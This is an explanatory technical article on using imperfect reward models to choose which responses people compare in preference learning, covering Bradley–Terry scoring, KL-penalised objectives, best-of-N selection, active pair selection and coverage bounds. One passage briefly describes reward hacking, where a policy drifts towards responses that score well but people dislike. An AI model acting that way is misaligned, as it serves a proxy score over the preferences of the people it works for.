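# Using an imperfect reward model to guide data collection in preference learning

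## Preference learning and the uses of a reward model

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response people pick. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

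The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes: people judge a language model's outputs, developers fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and an optimiser adjusts the language model until its outputs earn high scores. A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It is usually a language model with a new final layer.

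Human judgements are expensive. Reward models are easy to obtain because developers have published many for other tasks and languages, but these models only partly match the human preferences now being learned. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, studied whether such a model can still reduce the number of human labels needed by selecting which responses people compare.

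### From comparisons to scores

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and researchers who view it this way call it a policy. Sampling from the policy means drawing a response according to these probabilities, so two samples for the same prompt usually differ. A preference pair records a prompt, the response a person chose and the response they rejected.

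Learning from such pairs takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies to paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

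The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. So when two rewards differ by 1, roughly 27 labels in 100 favour the worse response, which is ordinary noise under the model. One label is weak evidence, so developers need many. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

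The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Comparisons therefore show which response is better, but not whether either is good. Lambert notes that sometimes both responses in a pair are wrong and the label marks the less bad one. A model can learn from such a pair, but it learns little about what a really good response looks like, so it matters which two responses a person sees.

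The hidden score is an idealisation. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists the ways real preferences depart from it: they drift, they depend on framing, they can form cycles, and they mix many qualities that a single number cannot separate. Most of the theory of guided collection still assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

### The objective and its penalty

Training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. The aim is a high true reward at a limited distance from that starting point:

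$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average true reward of the policy's responses. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over those responses; it is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The whole quantity $J(\pi)$ is the policy value. According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from fitting noise and bias in the labels, keeps responses varied, and protects the general knowledge that the reference policy learned from a far larger body of text.

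This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/$\beta$) and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 90% and B 10%, and B's true reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, B's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.27, and after normalising its probability is 23%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is $e^4$, about 55, and B's probability is 86%. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$ this way, so developers approximate the solution by training.

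Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference policy. Updates are largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

Replacing the true reward with a guide's scores in the solution formula gives the guide policy, which would be the best policy if the guide were right. A policy's value gap, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, is how far its value falls short of the best attainable value. The table works out the value gap for A and B with $\beta = 1$, a true reward of 0 for A and 1 for B, and two invented guides. One guide rates B above A by only 0.5, and the other rates A above B.

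| Policy | Probability of B | Average true reward | KL penalty | Policy value | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Timid guide's policy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Backward guide's policy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The timid guide ranks the responses correctly but still has a gap, because its policy moves too little probability to B. It still does better than the reference policy. The backward guide does worse than the model did before any preference training.

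### One round of online learning

The simplest way to gather preference pairs is offline, by sampling every response from the reference policy and having people label the pairs before training begins. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this wastes expensive feedback because the collection cannot adapt to earlier labels.

Online learning alternates between collecting data and training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a plain version of this loop. For each prompt, a person picks one of two responses sampled from the learned policy, meaning the current model. Once the batch is full, DPO trains the policy on it, and the updated policy generates the next batch. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same loop with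 a reward model. Each new pair is added to the dataset, the reward model is refitted to all of it, and the policy then trains against the new scores.

The schedule for collecting labels and training on them can greatly affect how many labels are needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compared several schedules on a language model with nine billion parameters. The best method updated the policy after every batch of 64 prompts and used a rule to pick informative pairs to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. However, the labels came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the tenfold saving was measured with simulated judges rather than people.

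Every round uses some policy to collect data, and that policy has a value gap. Adding the gaps up over $T$ rounds gives the regret:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

In the example of A and B, ten rounds of sampling add about 1.5 to the regret with the backward guide's policy and about 0.2 with the timid guide's. Theorists mostly care how fast the total regret grows. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average gap per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average gap to a tenth. Regret measures the policies that collected the data, and a developer can still train a separate, better policy on all of that data.

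### Why labels are scarce

A human preference label cost a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten, by Lambert's estimate, while a judgement from a leading AI model cost less than a cent. Human labels also arrive slowly. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing about half a million dollars and delivering weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data wasted while the two sides work out what they want.

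Collecting labels far in advance does not help much, because the most useful labels are on responses from the model in training or a closely related one, and old comparisons lose value as the model changes. Labelers also make mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite work in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. More careful labels cost more, so a fixed budget covers fewer of them.

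### Three jobs for a reward model

Ordinary RLHF uses the reward model as the objective, training the policy to maximise the model's scores minus a KL penalty. Any error in the scores therefore directly affects what the policy learns, and the policy can drift towards responses that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives this as the reason for the penalty.

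A reward model can also replace the human labeller. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) did this because open-source developers usually cannot afford human labels. Its reward model, trained on public preference data, labelled the new pairs in each later round. This works for many purposes, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while machine-made data has the opposite. Noise averages out over many labels, but a consistent bias remains however many labels a developer collects, and the policy learns it. Researchers also run experiments in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human labellers they cannot afford to hire. Many published savings in "human" labels are therefore savings in simulated labels.

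Here, the reward model is used as a guide to choose which responses people label. For instance, it might score several sampled responses and pass on the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection), which a person then compares with another response. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from training on AI feedback, which fits the policy to the surrogate's preferences, whereas a guide is meant to speed up learning of human preferences.

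When a reward model only selects which responses people compare, its mistakes don't directly become labels. If it overrates a response, a person can still reject it, and the dataset records that person's judgment. But the model's mistakes can waste the labelling budget on responses that people would never choose, or keep some kind of excellent response from ever being judged. Honest labels on the other responses can't make up for those missing comparisons, however many are collected.

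One reward model can do more than one of these jobs. In Asghari and colleagues' method, it both supplies the training signal and picks the comparisons. The policy produces sixteen responses to each prompt, and a person or simulator compares the pair on which a hundred variants of the reward model disagree most. This model keeps learning from the labels it helps collect, whereas a guide in Huang and colleagues' sense is fixed, so its scores don't change between rounds.

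It is also imperfect, in the sense that the guide policy has a value gap above zero. Many scoring rules fit this definition, and Huang and colleagues mention reward models from another language, general-purpose language models used as judges, and simple formulas such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with an expert's. Any of these may be close to human preferences on one task and useless on another, and a developer often cannot tell which in advance.

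The guide's gap stays fixed, while the learned policy's gap keeps shrinking if training goes well. Early on, a decent guide may be well ahead of a model trained on very few labels, and following it should give the judges better responses to compare. Given enough labels, the model will overtake any imperfect guide, and following the guide will then hinder data collection. Huang and colleagues describe their approach as "learn from an expert until surpassing it". Measuring the two gaps would show when to use the guide and when to drop it, but both depend on a true reward that nobody observes. The evidence therefore has to come from human comparisons, which the guide is meant to save.

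## How a reward model selects the responses people judge

Possible guides need different inputs to score a response. A reward model for a related task or another language needs only the prompt and the response. Text-similarity metrics such as ROUGE also need an expert's answer to compare with. BERTScore needs one too, but it compares numerical representations of the words, so a good paraphrase can still score well. Expert answers exist for public summarisation datasets but not for most of what people type into a chatbot. A general-purpose language model can judge without an expert answer, but each judgement requires a call to the model.

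Reward models often disagree with people about which response is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 earlier open reward models on 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The reward models picked the visitors' favourite between 52% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The language model GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked it 68% of the time. Votes are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would score below 100%.

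An average can also hide a consistent bias. On a different test, one of the group's earlier models chose the right response 72% of the time when both responses matched in style, but only 42% of the time when the wrong one was better presented. Using a model like that to guide data collection would direct the labelling budget towards polished wrong answers.

### Reading a policy as a reward model

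A language model can act as a guide even if nobody has trained it to score anything. The solution formula turns a reward into a policy, and solving it for the reward runs the conversion backwards:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model and $\pi_0$ is a starting policy used for comparison. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. A response scores well if $\pi$ gives it a higher probability than $\pi_0$ does. Huang and colleagues point out that $\pi_0$ can be chosen freely, so every language model is the best policy for some reward.

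In the example of A and B, the best policy raised B from 10% to 23% and cut A from 90% to 77%. With $\beta = 1$, the log ratios are 0.84 for B and −0.16 for A, and subtracting them gives the true difference of 1.

If $\pi_0$ gives every response the same probability, the score reduces to the model's log-probability for the response. Using the log-probability alone requires only one model, and Huang and colleagues used it to turn two language models into guides. But it can change the ranking when $\pi_0$ is not uniform. The best policy still gives A 77%, so its log-probability ranks A first, although B has the higher true reward. Log-probabilities combine what a model learned from preferences with the probabilities it assigned beforehand. They also tend to penalise long responses, since each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

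### Three ways to steer

A developer with a guide can use it to produce responses, to filter them, or to pick from pairs that already exist.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the guide policy | A prompt and a policy trained on the guide's scores | A response that the guide policy finds likely | A training run for each guide, then one generation per response |
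| Best-of-N | A prompt, N samples from the learned policy and the guide's score for each | The highest-scoring sample, or the top few | N generations and N scores per prompt |
| Select existing pairs | A pool of unlabelled pairs and a score for each response | A smaller set of pairs for people to label | Scoring the pool |

Sampling from the guide policy follows the theory most closely. In Huang and colleagues' theoretical algorithm, a person compares one response from the policy chosen for that round with one from the reference policy. If the guide is a language model, the developer can skip the training run and sample from it directly. In their experiments, this direct sampling worked less well than taking the best of 32 samples from the learned policy. They suspect that the guides' text was harder to learn from because it was too improbable under the learned policy.

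Best-of-N avoids the mismatch because every candidate comes from the model in training. A single sample has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth of that model's responses, as scored by the guide. The best of 4 has a 34% chance, and the best of 32 has a 97% chance. But the method is unlikely to find responses the model rarely writes. If an excellent response turns up once in a thousand samples, a batch of 32 contains it about 3% of the time.

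Best-of-N only approximates the guide policy. It uses only the order of the guide's scores, whereas the guide policy depends on the gaps between them. It also draws its candidates from the learned policy instead of the reference policy, so the candidates improve as training goes on.

### What a 70% guide buys

A reward model helps only when its choice keeps some responses from reaching the labeller. Suppose it picks the better of two samples 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. If the labeller then compares the same two samples, the model's choice makes no difference, because the labeller would have made the same comparison without it.

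Suppose the developer draws four samples, splits them into two pairs and keeps the response the guide scores higher in each pair. Suppose also that half of all responses are good and half are poor, and that the guide picks the good response from a mixed pair 70% of the time. A quarter of pairs contain two good responses and half contain one of each, so the chance that a kept response is good is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 60%. A person comparing the two kept responses sees two good ones in 36% of cases instead of 25%, and two poor ones in 16% instead of 25%. The share of comparisons between a good response and a poor one barely changes, from 50% to 48%. Each label requires four generations instead of two.

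With a larger N, the outcome depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes, not just on the 70% figure. A reward model whose mistakes are scattered will still tend to pick good responses from a batch of 32, but one that errs by favouring length will pick the longest, and heavy selection can then do harm.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most informative pairs to select from an existing pool are those whose two responses have similar scores. The information that one label gives about the difference in scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a person picks the first response. This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a difference of 1 and 0.05 for a difference of 3. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore favours near-ties, and its algorithms beat existing methods on reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling.

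But two responses can also tie because they are almost identical, and a label on such a pair reveals little about anything else. Shen, Sun and Ton (*Reviving The Classics*, 2025) recommend choosing pairs that differ moderately in reward and together cover many kinds of response. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features, and they choose the pairs whose labels would reveal most about the weights. If two responses differ by $d$ in a single feature with a weight of 1, a label's information about that weight is $p(1-p)d^2$. This is zero for a tie and peaks when $d$ is about 2.4, where people pick the better response 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient.

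The best way to choose pairs also depends on the labelling budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that Swiss InfoGain, a method modelled on Swiss-system tournaments, gave the best data when labels were limited. With a practically unlimited budget, a different ranking method did better than random pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each response's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to choose the next pair. It matched or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. A fixed guide can supply score differences for such rules, but it can't become less uncertain as labels arrive.

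Another option is to send people the pairs that a model judges badly. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video with sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 trial pairs in which the two clips were of similar quality, so human annotators labelled all 9,146 pairs of this kind.

Selection methods that help with synthetic labels may not help with human ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several selection methods on simulated control tasks, mostly with error-free synthetic labels. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods beat a version of itself that selected at random. Most selection rules assume one consistent judge, but a hard pair may be one that people disagree on.

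### What a model learns from best-of-N data

Best-of-N selection can supply the preference label as well as the candidate response. Many developers draw N responses, have a person or a program pick the best, and record it as preferred to one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from this data. Their results assume that the selector always picks the response with the highest true reward, which an imperfect reward model can only approximate.

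The answer depends on where the rejected response comes from. $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the chance that the best of N samples is $y$, $P_{\text{worst}}(y)$ is the chance that the worst of N samples is $y$, and $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the chance that a single sample is $y$.

| Rejected response | Reward that the model recovers, up to a constant for each prompt |
|---|---|
| A fresh single sample | $\log(P_{\text{best}}/P_{\text{base}})$ |
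| The worst of a separate batch of N | $\log(P_{\text{best}}/P_{\text{worst}})$ |
| A random loser from the same batch | No exact formula; approaches the first row as N grows |
| The worst of the same batch | No exact formula; approaches the second row, and much faster |

The formulas fail for a single batch because the winner always has the higher true reward. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing the two scores further apart, so the scores grow without limit unless the developer caps them.

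Both formulas put responses in the same order as the true reward, but they don't preserve the size of the gaps. When no single response has much probability, the first formula becomes $(N-1)\log F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is the share of samples that $y$ beats. With N = 2, the recovered scores imply that people prefer a response at the 90th percentile to one at the median 64% of the time. With N = 8, they imply 98% for the same two responses. A developer who trains a policy on these scores with a fixed $\beta$ will therefore push it further from the reference policy when N is larger.

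Guided collection avoids this distortion if people still supply the labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) showed that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average mismatch between predicted and actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the true reward makes every mismatch zero, whichever pairs the guide selects. Otherwise, the fit will be best on the pairs the guide selects most often.

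### Margin against connectivity

Even with the right target, the choice of pairs affects how many labels it takes to train a reward model. A pair's margin is the difference between the two responses' scores under the target reward. A large margin makes the order easy to learn, because a moderate error in the scores won't reverse it. In best-of-N data, margins grow roughly in proportion to N, and fastest for pairs with many other responses ranked between them.

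Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the data settle the comparisons that matter later. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two groups, two reward functions can fit the data equally well and disagree about A and C. The formal definition looks for the worst such case:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\text{average of } D^2 \text{ over the training pairs}}{\text{average of } D^2 \text{ over the test pairs}}.$$

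Here $f$ and $g$ are candidate reward functions, $D$ measures how much they disagree about the difference between a pair's two scores, and $\inf$ is the lowest ratio over all $f$ and $g$. A low value means that two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs but differ widely on the test pairs. Increasing N lowers connectivity. With a very large N, almost every comparison involves the single best response, and if the rejected response is the worst of N, the only pair left is the best against the worst.

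Real datasets show both effects. The earlier paper compares reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following data. HH-RLHF, which leans towards safety, had larger margins than SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but SHP had more than four times the connectivity to the test pairs, and training on it gave higher accuracy (78% against 74%). UltraFeedback itself had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, and training on it gave 82% accuracy.

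The trade-off suggests using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test with 16 items, a larger N won on small datasets, but N = 2 was at least as good from 8,192 pairs upwards and beat N = 8 by up to 10 points with 131,072 pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, where a reward model stood in for human judges, a small N caught up with a large one as the dataset grew but never beat it. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, which is a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses.

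Whether this saves human effort depends on how the best of the 16 responses is chosen. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues give the number of comparisons as $\log_2 N$, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons per prompt, 2,048 prompts require 30,720 human judgements, compared with 8,192 with N = 2. The method does save effort if a person can spot the best of 16 almost at a glance, as may be possible with images. It also saves effort if a guide picks the best response, but the guide's errors then affect the choice.

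A second experiment is less encouraging about using reward models to guide data collection. The researchers made responses in a chosen range of scores more or less common among the candidates before taking the best of four. Adding more high-scoring responses lowered the reward model's accuracy on all three tasks: safety, school mathematics and general instructions. For safety, adding low-scoring responses helped most, since the model had to learn the boundary between harmful and acceptable responses.

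A guide that favours high-scoring responses shifts the data in the direction that did worst here, but this test measured how well a reward model ranked responses across a whole benchmark. Training a policy mainly requires the right order among responses the policy might plausibly give, and comparisons between top responses are more useful for this. A developer who also wants a reusable reward model has reason to keep some unselected samples in the data.

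### Retraining the reward model where it errs

Liu and colleagues used reward models to choose data in nearly the opposite way. They searched for preference pairs that their reward model got wrong and retrained it between rounds, rather than directing labels towards responses that a fixed guide scores highly. They aimed to build a better reward model, and they used 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources instead of generating new responses.

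The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Annotators checked a "gold" set of pairs with help from search engines and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. In each round the team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the gold set. For every gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the team took up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, the number fell as its confidence rose, with four at 60% and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The reward model's errors therefore mainly affected which pairs the language models labelled, rather than which pairs people judged.

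The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a separate reward model on human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team kept a pair if its published label matched the judgment of this model and of either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs entered the final training set. People who checked samples of the filter's decisions agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed.

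The resulting reward model, with eight billion parameters, matched the Chatbot Arena votes 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier open model. The quality of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A model trained on 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the dataset beat the previous best open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely helped.

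Human work remained the bottleneck. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all, at 10 to 70 cents each. Within a single round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Over eight rounds, the version with human guidance rose from 71 to 79, while a version without it reached 74.

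Annotators improved the starting model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines for each pair and outside tools.

These experiments are strong evidence for the value of careful human labels, but weaker evidence for the value of selection. None of them compares pairs chosen from the reward model's errors with pairs chosen at random, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from choosing pairs this way.

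## Why a better guide collects more useful data

Theorists use the coverage coefficient to measure how well a collecting policy $\pi$ supplies the responses that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ favours:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right].$$

The coefficient is an average over responses drawn from the optimal policy, where each response contributes its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the collecting policy. It is 1 if the two policies are identical and larger otherwise. Omitting responses raises it far more than producing useless ones. A policy that produces useless responses half the time and otherwise copies the optimal policy has a coefficient of 2. A policy that never produces some response the optimal policy gives has an infinite coefficient, however rare that response is.

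### Coverage and the number of labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* of what can happen when the comparison data leaves out a response. Responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison in the dataset prefers a to b. DPO fits that label perfectly by cutting b's probability to zero, and any split of the remaining probability between a and c fits equally well. Training could therefore end with c at 50%, although c is the worst response and had a probability of only 10% under the reference policy.

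The general argument concerns errors in a learned reward. Let $D(y)$ be the error on response $y$, measured relative to a response from the reference policy. Labels reduce the error on responses that the collecting policy produces, but the final policy depends on the error on responses that the optimal policy produces. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|D| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D^2]}.$$

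The average error on the optimal policy's responses is at most twice the typical error on the collected responses when the coefficient is 4, but it could be ten times as large when the coefficient is 100.

Liu and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for a cautious training method, which looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well. Huang and colleagues extended the result to data that a changing series of policies collects. If $\hat\pi$ is the distilled policy trained on $n$ labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

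$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,e^{2R}\;\mathrm{Cov}(\pi)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $C$ is a fixed constant, and $\pi$ is the average of the policies that collect the data. The factor $e^{2R}$ appears because labels on pairs with very different rewards carry little information.

Under this formula, halving the coverage coefficient cuts the number of labels needed for a given guarantee to a quarter. That probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers set the weight that balances caution against fit without knowing the coverage. If the weight were tuned to the coverage, the number of labels needed would be proportional to the coefficient instead of its square.

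Kim and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error when all the data come from the initial policy. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the optimal and learned policies shrinks no faster than the coverage coefficient divided by the number of labels. They also show that coverage can improve during training without a guide. They measure coverage by how much the responses' features vary, not by raw probabilities, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable with the ones here.

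### From value to coverage

Nobody can compute the coverage coefficient in practice because the optimal policy is unknown. Huang and colleagues' main theoretical result, Lemma 3.1, bounds this coefficient using the value gap, which a developer can at least try to estimate from comparisons. The proof has three steps.

**The value gap is a KL divergence.** Substituting the earlier expression for the reward, $r^* = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, into the policy value cancels the reference policy and leaves, for each prompt,

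$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is zero for the optimal policy itself, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

This equality is exact. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from the same identity to analyse which pairs are worth labelling. Near the optimum, the value gap is then roughly quadratic in the policy's parameter errors.

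**Bounded ratios connect KL to coverage.** Let $t = \pi^*(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$ be the ratio for one response. Both quantities are averages over the collecting policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,t - 1 - \log t\,], \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\pi) - 1 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[(t-1)^2].$$

The second is known as the chi-squared divergence. Each expression is zero when $t=1$, but for large $t$ the first grows like $t$ and the second like $t^2$. A badly neglected response therefore adds far more to the coverage coefficient than to the value gap. Dividing one expression by the other gives

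$$\kappa(t) = \frac{(t-1)^2}{t-1-\log t},$$

which approaches 2 as $t$ approaches 1, rises with $t$, and is close to $t$ itself when $t$ is large. If no ratio exceeds $M$, the chi-squared divergence is at most $\kappa(M)$ times the KL divergence.

**The KL penalty limits the ratios.** When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, and so does $Z$. The optimal policy can't raise or lower any reference probability by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. The same limit holds for a guide policy if the guide's scores fall in the same range, so the ratio between the two policies is at most $e^{2R/\beta}$. Combining the steps gives Lemma 3.1:

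$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\!\left(e^{2R/\beta}\right)\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

This result holds for guide policies, for candidate learned policies within the same limits, and for averages of those candidates. As the value gap falls to zero, the coefficient falls to 1, so a good enough guide must produce the responses that the optimal policy favours.

Huang and colleagues' own proof is slightly longer and uses two inequalities from *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015). One bounds the chi-squared divergence by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, and the other reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Their constants multiply to exactly $\kappa$, so the extra step doesn't weaken the bound.

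### An example with three responses

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\beta = 1$. The table lists each guide by its scores for A, B and C.

| Collecting policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Value gap | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 | 0 | 1 |
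| Reference policy | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.78 |
| Guide (1, 1, 0) | 0.16, 0.48, 0.36 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
| Guide (1, 2, 0) | 0.09, 0.72, 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Guide (0, 1, 0) | 0.07, 0.54, 0.40 | 0.22 | 2.24 |

The guide scoring (1, 1, 0) doesn't distinguish between the two better responses but correctly ranks both above C. The guide's policy has a much smaller value gap and better coverage than the reference policy. Under the guarantee above, collecting data with the reference policy would take about twice as many labels.

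The guide with scores (1, 2, 0) also puts C last but swaps A and B. Its policy produces B most of the time and A slightly less often than the reference policy does. Its value gap is about the same as the reference policy's, and its coverage is a little worse, so using this guide is no better than having none.

The last guide, which scores the responses (0, 1, 0), fits the theory less well. Its policy has a higher value than the reference policy but clearly worse coverage, so a developer who chose between them by policy value would pick the worse collector. Value and coverage rank the two policies differently because they average over different responses. The guide policy rarely produces A, which has little effect on an average over its own responses. But because the optimal policy produces A 34% of the time, A's rarity under the guide policy has a large effect on the coverage coefficient.

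Lemma 3.1 allows this because it gives an upper limit on the coefficient and doesn't rank policies. Huang and colleagues' first design principle, to follow the policy with the highest value, goes further than the lemma. The principle is a sensible heuristic, but it can fail even with three responses.

### Why the result needs the KL penalty

Without the penalty, a policy can be almost optimal and still collect no useful data. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. One arm has reward $R$ and the others have reward $R - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. With $\beta = 0$, the best policy always picks the best arm. A policy that always picks one of the others has a value gap of only $2\varepsilon$, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because its data never include the best arm.

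The penalty lowers the value of policies that rarely pick an arm the reference policy picks often. Take two arms with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and a reference policy that picks each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy picks the better arm only 52.5% of the time. A policy that always picks the worse arm has a value gap of 0.74, compared with 0.1 without the penalty, mostly because it never picks an arm that the reference policy picks half the time. Nearly deterministic policies like this one can't be close to optimal, so the researchers can exclude them before collecting any labels.

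The protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same policy's value gap is back to about 0.1.

### How tight is the bound?

In the three-response example, $R = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so the lemma uses $\kappa(e^4)$, about 58. For the guide scoring (1, 1, 0), the lemma's upper bound on the coverage coefficient is 5.8, while the true value is 1.24. For the reference policy, the bound is 16.5 and the true value is 1.78.

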